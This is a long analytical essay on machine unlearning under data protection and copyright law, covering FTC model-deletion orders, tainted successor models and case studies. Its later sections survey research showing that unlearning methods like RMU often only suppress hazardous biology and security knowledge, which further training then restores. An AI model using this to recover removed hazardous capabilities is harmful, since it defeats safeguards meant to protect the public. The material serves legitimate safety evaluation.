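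Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data, only fragments of words and the mathematical relationships between them. On this reading, people can make demands about a chatbot's outputs but not about the model behind it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position that December. In Opinion 28/2024, it advised regulators to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A developer may treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone, using any means they are reasonably likely to use, could extract data about the people in the training set or obtain it through prompts. The Board suggested checking how well the model resists known attacks, including attempts to find out whether it was trained on a particular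 person's data. The opinion guides national regulators but does not bind courts.

California law adopts a version of the contents view. AB 1008, in effect since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy act to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. But the act's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, and the act excludes much information that is already public, so text gathered from a news website would often not be covered.

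Personal data is information about a person, whatever words express it, so a model could contain a patient's diagnosis even if it cannot reproduce any sentence of the letter that stated it. Cooper and Grimmelmann's requirement of a near-exact copy is therefore too strict for a patient, though it makes sense for a publisher.

### When the source is gone but the content remains

The contents view handles duplicates easily. If a model reproduces a news story, it contains the story, and nobody has to work out which of 300 copies it learned the story from. The view has more trouble when content turns up in a model that was never trained on the source.

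CommonCanvas learned to draw Mickey Mouse from people's own photographs of the character. If the training data included no official Disney picture, the model cannot have memorised one. If its drawing also does not closely match any single photograph, the model has not memorised anything by Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, even though Disney would recognise the character at once. A looser version of the contents view, in which the model contains Mickey because it can draw him, would imply that the model also contains every other picture it can draw, including ones that nobody has made yet.

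Text raises the same difficulty. When Liu and colleagues retrained a model without the exact copies of certain passages, it could still complete many of them. Near-duplicates remained in the data, so the new model can reasonably be said to have contained most of the passages it completed. But some passages could still be completed even after near-duplicates were removed, and many of those were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. A model that has learned to count this way can produce such a passage without having stored any document that contains it.

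A model that can output a text therefore holds a copy of a work only if the text came from that work, directly or through other copies. This requirement is familiar in copyright law. In Francis Day & Hunter v Bron (1963), two popular songs had very similar opening bars, but the English Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the evidence did not show that the later composer had taken the tune from the earlier song, even unconsciously. The Munich court reasoned similarly when it ruled out chance and steering by the user and inferred that the melodies had come from the model.

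So causation remains part of what "copy" means in copyright law, but the required link is weaker than but-for causation. A model that learned a song from 50 recordings still copied the song, even though it could have learned it from any 49 of them.

Under data protection law, if a chatbot correctly infers a patient's diagnosis from what it learned about other people, its answer is personal data about the patient, even if the letter recording the diagnosis was never in the training data. Retraining without the letter would not prevent that answer, so the developer would have to suppress it. The view that a model's contents matter can therefore support a demand that machine unlearning cannot meet.

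The contents view can also miss an influence. Whether a model counts as containing a letter depends on the best extraction method anyone has tried, so a developer might honestly report that the letter is not in the model, and a researcher might extract it a year later. Certified removal with a small ε, by contrast, protects even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. A letter may also change how a model describes patients with a rare disease without ever becoming retrievable, in which case the contents view would find nothing to erase.

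### A wrong that later changes cannot undo

Supporters of the history view think that searching a finished model for traces starts too late. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, a paper for ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They criticise an assumption they call *output equivalence*, which is that a developer has complied with the law if the model's outputs match those of a model trained without the disputed data. For the sake of argument, they suppose that the developer achieves this perfectly. For every prompt x and reply y,

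P(y given x) in the changed model = P(y given x) in the retrained model.

Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that a developer who removes a work's effect from a model would still be liable for copying the work. Under copyright law, the wrong is complete as soon as someone makes an unlawful copy. Suppose a developer downloads an unlicensed book, loads it into a computer's memory repeatedly during training, and later removes its effect from the model. The removal might reduce the damages, but the developer would still have copied the book. Utsunomiya and colleagues compare the developer to a thief who returns stolen property.

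Some proponents of this view also argue that a model's parameters may themselves be an unlawful copy. American law requires a copy to be stable and to let people perceive the work, either directly or with a machine. Parameters are stable files, and people have extracted works from them. In Micro Star v FormGen (1998), an American appeals court treated numerical files as infringing because a computer could use them to recreate protected material.

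Contract law may impose liability even where copyright does not. In ProCD v Zeidenberg (1996), another American appeals court enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a collection of telephone listings, although copyright did not protect the listings. A developer who trains a commercial model on data licensed only for research could likewise be in breach of contract.

The argument about completed wrongs is convincing, since nothing a developer does later can change whether an act was unlawful when it happened. The argument about parameters fits badly with the assumption of perfect unlearning. If the developer has retrained the model without the book or any copy of it, the parameters no longer contain a copy, and only the past wrong remains. The book may still be in the parameters if the developer has only added an output filter.

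The history view also requires the original training to have been unlawful, which is often the main dispute. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that two California judges decided in June 2025 that AI companies' training was fair use, an American exception to copyright. In September 2026, an appeals court rejected the same defence for ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. Utsunomiya and colleagues expect fair use to fail for generative models because their outputs compete with the works they trained on. In GEMA v Suno, the Munich court applied American law to training that had taken place in the United States and rejected the defence, partly because the songs had reappeared in the outputs.

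Someone who relies on a model's history also has to prove it. In Like Company v Google, a Hungarian publisher claimed that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. Advocate General Szpunar advised the EU's Court of Justice not to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had used the articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 3 November 2026). He still considered that training involves acts of reproduction. His opinion does not bind the Court. Outputs can help prove what a model was trained on, since a model that recites an article has very probably trained on a copy of it. But a publisher whose articles left no visible trace will usually need the developer's records.

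### Can a model be unlawful if it contains nothing?

Getty's appeal could bring the history view into English law. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). British copyright law also uses the term for an imported article if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty could therefore win because of how Stability AI made the model, even if the model stores no photographs. The High Court rejected this argument, holding that it made no difference that Stability AI might have used copies of Getty's pictures to develop the model (Managing IP, *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*). But in giving permission to appeal, the judge called the point "both novel and important" (quoted in Mondaq).

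The European Data Protection Board tends toward the opposite view on personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, it considered a developer who trains a model unlawfully on personal data and then makes the model truly anonymous. The Board concluded that the GDPR would not apply to the later use of the model, so the earlier breach should not make that use unlawful. Regulators could still penalise the developer for the training.

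The Board's approach seems more sensible if the complaint is about privacy, because a model that reveals nothing about anyone does no further harm to the people in its training data. It is less satisfactory if the complaint is that the developer gained unfairly. Utsunomiya and colleagues point out that unlicensed data saves a developer the cost of a licence and lets it release a model sooner. Deleting the data afterwards removes neither advantage. If deletion were the only penalty, companies would have little reason to ask permission first.

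### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used a remedy that addresses this unfair advantage. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces it to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica. The company had collected personal data from Facebook users by deception and used it to build tools for targeting political advertisements. The FTC ordered the company to delete the data and any algorithms that originated from it "in whole or in part".

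In 2021, the FTC made a similar order against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had trained facial recognition on its users' pictures. The company had let users believe that it deleted their photos when they closed their accounts. The FTC later made similar orders against the companies behind a children's weight-loss app, an education service and the Ring doorbell camera, and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. By January 2025, it had also applied the remedy to several companies that traded in people's location or browsing data.

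The FTC has not used the remedy every time. When it accused Amazon in 2023 of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings, it limited the use of those recordings in future models but let Amazon keep its existing models. The order against Ring made an exception where deletion was technically infeasible. The FTC usually imposes these orders through settlements, and Wilf-Townsend found in 2025 that no court had ruled on when it is right to destroy a model. Private parties have also sought the remedy. The *New York Times* has asked a court to order the destruction of all OpenAI models that incorporate *Times* articles.

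The FTC's wording closely follows the history view. The FTC only has to show that the company used the unlawful data to make the model, not that the data changed the model in any particular way or that anyone could extract the data.

### Should successor models count as tainted?

A company ordered to destroy a model might already have used it to train another. It could have trained the new model to imitate the old one's answers, or trained it on text the old one generated, without using the unlawful data again. One proposal is to treat every such successor as tainted. This would prevent a company from keeping the benefit of unlawful data by transferring that benefit to a new model, and a broad reading of the FTC's words "in whole or in part" might already allow this approach.

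To make a model's ancestry easier to check, Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest linking each change in its parameters to proof that the rights holders agreed to the use of their data. If a source turned out to be unlawful, the developer would go back to a version saved before training on that source and continue training on other data. They prefer this to unlearning because it provides a record that an auditor can check. However, the replacement is a model that never trained on the source, which is what the retraining definition of unlearning requires, so the proposal brings back the comparison that the history view seemed to avoid.

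A rule that taints all successors would extend to later models indefinitely. Suppose a model trained on unlawful data generated 1% of the training text for a second model, which generated 1% of the training text for a third. The first model's text would have an indirect share of at most about 0.01% in the third, but the third would still originate "in part" from the unlawful data. Much of the text on the web now comes from AI models, so almost any new model could have a tainted ancestor.

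American courts have had to limit a similar rule in criminal law. They generally exclude evidence that the police obtained through an unlawful search, including further evidence that the search led to ("fruit of the poisonous tree"). But in Wong Sun v United States (1963), the Supreme Court refused to exclude everything that the police would not have found but for the illegal act. In Nix v Williams (1984), it allowed evidence that the police would inevitably have discovered lawfully. Both limits depend on how the unlawful act led to the evidence. A workable rule for successor models would probably need similar limits, such as an exception for a successor that would have been just as good without the tainted model's help.

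### The case for proportionality

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, since any amount of unlawful data is enough to require deletion of the whole model. The rule did little harm in the early cases, because Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum had built specialised tools that probably owed most of their value to the unlawful data. In a general-purpose language model, however, the unlawful data may be a tiny share of the total. Wilf-Townsend estimates that the complete works of Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009% of the 13 trillion tokens reportedly used to train GPT-4. If training on Shakespeare had been unlawful, the rule would require the destruction of GPT-4, even though most of its users want help with tasks such as coding or translation. The rule would require the same if a single 500-word blog post had been used unlawfully.

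This would also let anyone with a valid claim about one document threaten to destroy a company's most valuable product and demand a settlement far larger than the harm. Wilf-Townsend fears that few companies would then invest in large models, even useful ones.

FTC officials often defend the remedy as a form of *disgorgement*, which makes wrongdoers give up what they gained from a wrong. Wilf-Townsend replies that disgorgement is limited to the profit attributable to the wrong. The plaintiff must offer evidence for a reasonable estimate of that profit, and a court will not award gains that are too remote from the wrong. The court therefore has to consider causation when it decides on a remedy, even if causation played no part in deciding whether the developer broke the law.

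Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts start by estimating the model's value and how much of that value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, destroying the model is usually appropriate. If not, a court should consider whether the developer knowingly broke the law, and compare the harm from keeping the model with the loss from destroying it. Courts take a similar approach in property law when someone builds slightly over a boundary by mistake. They often let the building stand and order the owner to pay the neighbour, but they are less forgiving if the owner knew where the boundary was.

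This is a fair answer to the "no bad bytes" rule, but it relies on measuring how much a plaintiff's data adds to the model's value, and that amount may not be well defined. If a million authors sue separately, a court can tell each of them that their books add almost nothing, and no court will ever order the model destroyed. If they sue together, their books may account for much of what the model can do. Wilf-Townsend accepts that destruction might be justified if huge portions of the training data were unlawful. But the result would depend on who sued together, much as the artists' claims did in Liang and Lu's example.

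Courts can also respond to a completed wrong without ordering the model changed or destroyed. According to The Rio Times, Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. It also required Anthropic to destroy its pirated files but allowed it to keep its models.

### The patient, the news subject and the illustrator

The patient's letter in Case A appears only once in the training data, so a large model is unlikely to have memorised its text and probably doesn't contain it under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition. But the patient cares about the diagnosis rather than the wording. In the earlier example, the model gave the diagnosis with a probability of 0.30, so anyone could obtain it within a few attempts. It would then be hard to call the model anonymous under the European Data Protection Board's test, and the patient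 could rely on Article 17.

On the history view, the patient may have a complaint even if the model reveals nothing, because the developer may have had no legal right to use the letter. But in a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person can get compensation for a breach of the GDPR only if they suffered damage and the breach caused it. Under Wilf-Townsend's test, a court would be unlikely to destroy a model over one letter that added almost nothing to its value. It might do so if the model kept revealing the diagnosis and the developer had no other way to stop it.

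The contents view works best for the news story in Case B, because the developer can't excuse each copy by pointing to the others. The person in the news could still lose under the exception for freedom of expression, which requires weighing the public's interest in the story against the person's privacy. The history view helps this person less, because newspapers may have published the story lawfully and a person doesn't own the copyright in articles about them. The developer might still have broken data protection law, though. If a regulator ordered erasure because of the model's contents, the developer would still have to find out which copies and paraphrases kept the story in the model, which is a causal question.

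In Case C, the contents view does little for the illustrator unless someone can extract one of the 200 pictures from the model. A style is not a near-exact copy, and copyright generally does not protect it. The history view gives the illustrator a much better claim, because the developer copied all 200 pictures during training. If that copying was unlawful, it does not matter that millions of similar pictures would have taught the model the same style.

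The illustrator might be paid without having to prove what the pictures contributed to the model. For works registered in time, American law allows *statutory damages*, normally at least $750 per work, without proof of loss or profit. For 200 separately registered pictures, that would be at least $150,000. But if the illustrator asked for the model to be destroyed, Wilf-Townsend's test would require the court to estimate how much of the model's value came from those 200 pictures among millions.

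## Relearning tests and the removal of dangerous knowledge

A developer who removes a hazardous technique from a model is trying to prevent harm, not to compensate an author or erase a particular document. The danger is the same whether the model learned the technique from one manual, thousands of papers or another model's answers, so some researchers ignore the source and ask how easily someone could recover the technique. In a *relearning test*, they train the model further after unlearning and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. If the model needs much less training than one that never had the knowledge, some of that knowledge probably remained after unlearning.

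Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require real removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. Relying on suppression is reasonable only if outsiders cannot train the model, because further training can undo it, sometimes by accident.

### Measuring leftover knowledge

Suppose a multiple-choice test measures the hazardous knowledge, and the developer would worry about any model that scored s or more. Let C₁(s) be the cost of the further training that brings the unlearned model up to s. Let C₀(s) be the cost of bringing a never-trained baseline up to s with the same texts. The share of the cost that leftover knowledge saves is

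L(s) = 1 − C₁(s)/C₀(s).

An L of 0 means the unlearned model is no easier to teach than a model that never had the knowledge, and an L of 1 means it needs no teaching. All the numbers in this table are invented. Guessing gives 25%, and s is 60%.

| Model | Score before further training | Cost of reaching 60% | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 0 | 1 |
| Never-trained baseline | 25% | 40 | 0 |
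| Unlearned with method P | 25% | 2 | 0.95 |
| Unlearned with method Q | 27% | 36 | 0.10 |
| Unlearned with method R | 25% | 60 | −0.50 |

Methods P and R look equally good before any further training, but method P has left almost all of the knowledge in place. Method R has made the model harder to teach than one that never had the knowledge, so it must have added an obstacle to learning it. A developer worried about weapons would welcome that obstacle, although the model would fail certified removal.

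L measures how much knowledge is left in a model, and a model with a low L can still be unsafe. If anyone could teach the never-trained baseline the technique for a few hundred dollars, they could teach it to a model with an L of 0 for the same amount. C₁ measures how well the model is protected against this.

Most experiments give every model the same amount of further training and report how far its score rises. With method P, two units of training raise the score from 25% to 60%, a gain of 35 points. If the same training raised the baseline from 25% to 29%, the training itself would account for four of those points and leftover knowledge for the other 31. Researchers need the baseline to separate the two.

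### Facts that return after training on something else

Retraining a model on the deleted texts reveals little about whether it had kept their information, because any model can learn from them. Retraining it on other texts is more informative. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts that could not be guessed from one another, retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. For facts from the models' main training, the retraining restored 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

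The texts can be even less closely related. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) recounts that training on chemistry questions has undone the unlearning of business questions. It also describes an experiment in which a model unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then reproduced it after training on short descriptions of the characters. The descriptions gave only general facts, such as Harry's date of birth, and could not have taught the model the novel's wording.

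Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, made small language models unlearn facts about celebrities, such as which country a person comes from. One model's accuracy on these facts fell from 92% to 0%. They then retrained it on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the others. Its accuracy rose to between 18% and 68%, depending on which of six existing methods had been used for the unlearning.

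Retraining the model on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with celebrities raised its accuracy to between 14% and 33%. This is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it looks, since guessing on this benchmark would give about 33%. A model that is always wrong is avoiding the right answers, and if it stops avoiding them, its score will rise without any knowledge coming back. Some results after retraining on forgotten facts are well above 33%, so guessing cannot explain them.

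Yang and colleagues also estimated how much each unit in the network raised or lowered the probability of the forgotten answer, before and after unlearning. Unlearning did more to make other units inhibit the answer than to weaken the units that supported it. If it had removed the knowledge, the supporting units should have lost most of their effect. Further training can weaken the inhibiting units and make the answer likely again. Yang and colleagues then added a penalty that discourages new inhibition during unlearning. With this method, retraining on a tenth of the facts brought accuracy to only 15% in one model and 5% in another.

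*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) also describes a method meant to change what happens inside the network. It trains a language model until a small second network can no longer distinguish the model's internal activity on toxic text from its activity on harmless text. The paper reports that the resulting models, which had at most about two billion parameters, resisted relearning better than models treated with earlier methods. But toxicity is more a way of writing than a body of facts, and a fluent model that had never seen an insult could probably learn to produce one quickly. This resistance may therefore come from an added obstacle, as with method R, and it does not show that the method would remove a technical skill.

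### Similar topics or similar sentences?

If harmless text can bring knowledge back, developers need to know which texts can do this. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) created a benchmark called BLUR, which includes texts at three levels of relatedness to each topic that a model had unlearned. None of the texts contained the answers to the test questions. For Harry Potter, the closest texts described Harry, the next were about wizards and magic in general, and the most distant were *lorem ipsum*, a meaningless placeholder text. Existing unlearning methods did much worse on BLUR than on earlier benchmarks, and more closely related texts seemed to bring back more knowledge.

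Yoon, Hong and colleagues found a flaw in that comparison. The sets of text differed in size, and each model trained on its set once, so models with larger sets trained for longer. When they gave every model the same number of training steps and recorded its best result during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, even the meaningless Latin worked about as well as the other texts.

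Recording the best of many fluctuating results makes every kind of text look more effective than it usually is. The score also measured how closely an answer's wording matched the original model's, so a model damaged by unlearning may score higher just by writing fluently again. But the Latin text contained nothing about Harry Potter, so any facts that returned must already have been in the model.

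To find out what did drive recovery, Yoon, Hong and colleagues used 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A model that had trained on all of them then unlearned ten authors. The test was whether it could give an author's full name when asked, for example, who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. They compared two kinds of further training:

- other questions about the same ten authors, such as where a named author was born;
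- questions asking for the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the test questions.

They measured similarity by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into another, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. The questions about different authors averaged 0.45 in similarity to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors.

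Training on similarly worded questions restored the names more effectively than training on texts about the same authors, with all three unlearning methods tested. With one version of gradient ascent, training on the questions brought names back after a few steps, while training on the texts never did. This is surprising because the texts contained the names and could have taught them to the model, while the questions did not contain them.

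Yoon, Hong and colleagues explain that sentences with the same structure produce similar activity inside the unlearned model, so training on one changes the parameters in much the same direction as training on another. The model may have learned to withhold an answer whenever a question takes a certain form. When the researchers reworded the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, the names became harder to bring back, and the model lost less of its other knowledge.

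### TRIAGE and the methods that looked best

The clearest evidence about hazardous knowledge comes from Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology and computer security that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful to an attacker. They applied 12 unlearning methods to a language model with eight billion parameters, then gave 11 of the resulting models the same small amount of further training on related text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the methods. Before unlearning, the model scored 69.8% on the hazardous biology questions and 75% on a small set of harmless computer-security questions.

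| Method | Hazardous biology, after unlearning | Hazardous biology, after relearning | Harmless security, after unlearning | Harmless security, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9 | 68.7 | 30 | 75 |
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 50 | 75 |
| SimNPO | 50.2 | 69.7 | 50 | 75 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 69.4 | 55 | 75 |
| DPO | 64.1 | 69.8 | 70 | 80 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 40 | 40 |

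Before relearning, Adaptive RMU looked like the best of the first five methods, with a score close to guessing, and DPO looked like the worst. Relearning raised the Adaptive RMU model's score the most and the DPO model's the least. All five models ended near the original score, so those that had fallen furthest had the most to regain, and DPO's smaller gain does not mean that it removed more knowledge. On the biology questions, each model recovered at least 97% of what it had lost. When the same five methods were used on a smaller model with three billion parameters, relearning recovered between about 80% and 99% of the loss across both hazardous subjects.

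We would expect this from how RMU works. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Beyond Forgetting* as pushing the model's internal activity on forget-set text in a random direction. The resulting noise makes the knowledge hard for the model to reach, but the method can do this without removing the knowledge.

Gradient ascent seems to have resisted relearning completely, and it would have ranked first if the models had been tested only on relearning. But it also destroyed the model's general ability. The model's score on general questions fell from 66% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

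Damage from unlearning can also make the recovery of hazardous knowledge look larger than it is. With adaptive RMU, accuracy on the harmless security questions fell from 75% to 30%, then returned to 75% with relearning. Relearning had restored a whole area of the model's knowledge, so the hazardous answers returned partly because the damage was repaired. In another model, Zephyr, gradient ascent had reduced general accuracy to 26%, and relearning then raised the hazardous score by about 17 points. Some of that gain probably came from the model becoming able to answer questions again.

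Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much each method had changed the parameters' sensitivity to the hazardous text. Across the 11 models, larger changes tended to go with larger recoveries (rank correlation 0.65). A developer therefore cannot show that knowledge is gone by pointing to a large change inside the model.

### Was the knowledge still there?

Knowledge that returns quickly after further training may have been in the model all along. But the knowledge may also have come from the new text, the model may have deduced it from what it kept, or the training may have repaired a general fault in the model. Testing each of these explanations requires a separate control.

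| Other explanation for a rising score | Controls |
|---|---|
| The new text taught the answers | Test facts that the text does not contain, and train the never-trained baseline on the same text |
| The model deduced the answers | Test arbitrary facts, and use a baseline with the same remaining knowledge |
| Further training repaired damage | Test harmless questions on nearby subjects, and apply the unlearning method to the baseline too |
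| The model went back to guessing | Compare the score with the guessing rate, or ask questions without a list of answers |

Applying the unlearning method to the baseline, which has nothing to unlearn, would do it much the same damage as the method does to the model trained on the hazardous data. If both models then received the same further training and the baseline recovered less hazardous knowledge, repair of that damage could not by itself explain the difference.

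The experiment with invented authors handles these problems best. The similarly worded questions left out the authors' names, so they could not have taught the model those names. A model might guess from a birthplace that an author has an Arabic surname, but only the exact full name counted as correct. A model that had never trained on the dataset would therefore score almost zero, so there was no need to train one as a baseline. Any names the model recovered must have still been in it after unlearning. But like the earlier evidence from fictional authors, this result may not carry over to a hazardous skill learned in the main training.

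TRIAGE is less conclusive, because the further training used text from the hazardous subjects, which may have contained some of the answers. Three of the unlearning methods had hardly changed the model, and the same further training raised those models' hazardous scores by less than one percentage point. The text therefore added little to what they could already answer. This makes it unlikely that gains of 30 points came from teaching, but still possible, because the text may have mainly covered questions that the original model could already answer. A never-trained baseline would settle the question.

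### Deducing what was removed

A model can sometimes infer a deleted fact from other facts it retains. Suppose a developer removes the statement that Anna is Ben's aunt but keeps the statements that Anna is Carla's sister and that Carla is Ben's mother. The model can still work out that Anna is Ben's aunt, and so could a model that had never trained on the deleted statement.

Language models can infer a fact from clues scattered across their training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris, although no single training example contained that fact. Removing every explicit mention of a fact can therefore leave enough clues for a model to recover it.

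If both the unlearned model and the never-trained baseline can deduce a technique from ordinary chemistry, both will reach the worrying score with little relearning, and L will be close to 0. That correctly indicates that the removed texts left little behind, but it would be dangerous to take it as reassurance that nobody could use the model to make a weapon. A developer who cares about that risk has to look at C₁, the amount of relearning needed, and treat a technique that the model can deduce as one that it already contains.

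The developer could also remove some of the clues, but many of them are useful. Hu and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is made from botulinum toxin, which someone could also use as a weapon. A model that had lost everything connected with the toxin could not answer the question.

### Models that never learned it

For knowledge a model picks up in its main training, a true never-trained baseline has to be a model trained from scratch on data that lacks that knowledge. Hu and colleagues note that training such a model is usually impractical, partly because researchers may be unable to tell which documents gave the original model an ability.

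In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models by removing text related to biological threats from the training data, then training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models kept their unrelated abilities and withstood further training on hazardous text more than ten times better than models with existing protections added after training. If that factor applied directly to the amount of training needed to relearn the material, L for those protections would be above 0.9. This is only a rough guide, since the protections were not all unlearning methods and the amount of training needed depends on the score one chooses.

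Filtering is better evidence of absence than unlearning, because there is no original knowledge for further training to uncover. But a model trained on filtered data is still an imperfect baseline. If the filter misses some hazardous text, the baseline will learn too quickly and make L too low. If the filter also removes useful background, such as ordinary virology, the baseline will have to learn that too, which makes L too high. A fair comparison needs a baseline that lacks the dangerous technique but otherwise has the same knowledge as the unlearned model, and nobody can separate the technique from related knowledge exactly.

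Filtering also limits only what a model can recall. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. A person who already has the right paper may therefore need the model only to explain it.

### When someone else does the retraining

If a stranger retrains a published model and uses it to cause harm, the developer might blame the stranger. In tort law, the retraining resembles an intervening act, but the developer's conduct may still be a factual cause. If the stranger lacked the resources to teach the technique to a never-trained model, both the leftover knowledge and the retraining were necessary for the harm. L measures how much of those resources the developer's earlier training saved the stranger.

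Whether the retraining excuses the developer depends partly on whether the developer could have foreseen it. In March v Stramare, the driver's carelessness was foreseeable and did not excuse the people who had parked the truck. Further training is at least as easy to foresee, since, as Yang and colleagues point out, many companies let customers train their models and others publish the parameters. A hospital that accidentally restores a hazardous skill by training a model on its own records has not been careless, so its retraining would be a weak reason to excuse the developer.

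A stranger who sets out to build a weapon is different, since a deliberate wrong usually relieves an earlier defendant of liability. There are exceptions when the defendant was supposed to guard against that very wrong. In Home Office v Dorset Yacht (1970), young offenders escaped from an island camp while the officers in charge were asleep, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, even though the offenders had acted deliberately. A developer that removes a technique to keep it from weapon-makers is in a similar position, because it can hardly say that it never expected one to try. It might still avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care. A relearning test before release would be good evidence of that, but releasing a model that had failed the test would count against the developer.

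### Judging the hazardous technique

Relearning tests suit Case D better than any test that starts from a list of documents, because the developer does not need to know which of the 4,000 papers taught the model the technique. The developer needs questions that test whether the model can put the technique together, some harmless questions on nearby subjects, and people who can try several kinds of further training under secure conditions.

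The questions have to cover the whole technique. If the model had lost only one of the four steps, it would fail a test of the complete technique, but a stranger would need to teach it only that step, and one paper might be enough. A never-trained model that had the other three steps would need just as little training, so L would be 0 even though the model was still poorly protected. Removing several steps would increase the training needed, as long as the model could not deduce them from ordinary science.

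If the technique comes back quickly under good controls, the developer knows that the removal failed. If it does not come back, the developer knows only that these attempts failed, and someone with more money or better-chosen text might succeed. C₁ is therefore always the lowest cost found so far. Ataee and Triantafillou, for example, used a single small amount of training and expect that a stronger attempt would recover more from every model.

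On present evidence, a low WMDP score after unlearning does not justify publishing a model's parameters. The five methods that reduced hazardous knowledge in TRIAGE's main model while leaving it working all failed after a little further training. Filtering the data before training offers better protection, but it can't be applied to a model that has already been trained. Suppressing the knowledge may be acceptable if the developer keeps the parameters private, does not let customers train the model, and guards against theft of the parameters and prompts designed to get around the suppression.

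### What relearning would show about the patient's letter

In Case A, a relearning test could reveal a trace of the letter that ordinary prompts miss. The developer could train a copy of the model on letters about other patients, written in the same form, and then ask it for this patient's diagnosis. The copy could not learn the diagnosis from those letters, but it might learn which illnesses are common, so the developer would need to compare the result with the copy's answers about similar patients whose letters were never in the training data.

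Suppose the retrained model gives this patient's true diagnosis a probability of 0.20, and gives the true diagnoses of 1,000 comparable patients an average probability of 0.05, with none above 0.12. The extra probability would be strong evidence that the model still contained information about this patient. It would not prove that the letter was the source, because another document might have mentioned the illness. To find out whether it was, the developer would have to retrain without the letter.

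If the patient's diagnosis were no more probable than anyone else's, that would be weaker evidence, because the letter may have left a trace too faint for this test, or one that a different choice of letters would reveal. Certified removal would give the patient more assurance, because its limit also covers anything someone later does with the parameters, including further training. With ε = 0.1, if a model that never saw the letter gave the diagnosis in 10% of relearning runs, the certified model could give it in at most about 11%.

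The test also has a drawback for the patient. To recognise the diagnosis, the developer must keep a record of it, even though the patient asked for that information to be erased. The developer could ask the patient's permission to keep the record, or let an independent auditor hold it and delete it after the test.

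## Which comparison to make and who has to prove it

Suppose a patient and a developer agree to apply the but-for test to the patient's letter. They can still disagree about the result, because they must also decide which model to compare with the existing one, how different the two must be, and what evidence to accept. If the evidence is inconclusive, a court or regulator must decide which of them loses.

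### One dataset, many possible models

Because training involves chance, "the model without the letter" is a range of models, some more likely than others. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that researchers should study how the whole range changes when they remove an item. Let P be the distribution of some output over training runs with the item, and Q its distribution over runs without it. Then

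distributional influence = Δ(P, Q),

where Δ is any measure of how far apart the two distributions are. If Δ is the difference between the averages, this is the leave-one-out effect. Δ could also be the difference in spread, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the results in P to turn them into Q.

Variation between training runs can easily hide a small effect. Suppose models trained with the letter give the diagnosis an average probability of 0.32, and models trained without it give 0.30. Suppose also that the results in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the developer trains one model of each kind, the model without the letter will give the higher probability about 44% of the time. The developer would need about 200 models of each kind before the expected difference was twice its standard error, a common rule of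 thumb for ruling out chance. Training 400 large language models to test the effect of one letter is impractical.

Estimates that avoid retraining have the same problem. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two pictures. Established methods gave one of those pictures a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

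A patient may reply that the average over imaginary models is irrelevant, because the complaint is about the one model that the developer released. A court likewise asks what caused the particular fire in front of it. The developer could fix every random choice, as MAGIC does, and remove only the letter. Someone would still have to decide whether to leave the letter's place empty, which keeps the later batches as they were, or to move every later document forward by one place, which changes them all. To settle a dispute about one model, the parties would need the original starting values and data order, while a dispute about typical models would need repeated training runs, probably on a smaller scale.

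### What the average can hide

Suppose every model trained without the letter gives the diagnosis a probability of 0.10. With the letter, one model in ten gives it a probability of 1, and the other nine give it 0. The average is 0.10 in both cases, so the leave-one-out effect is zero, even though the letter creates a one-in-ten chance of a model that always reveals the diagnosis.

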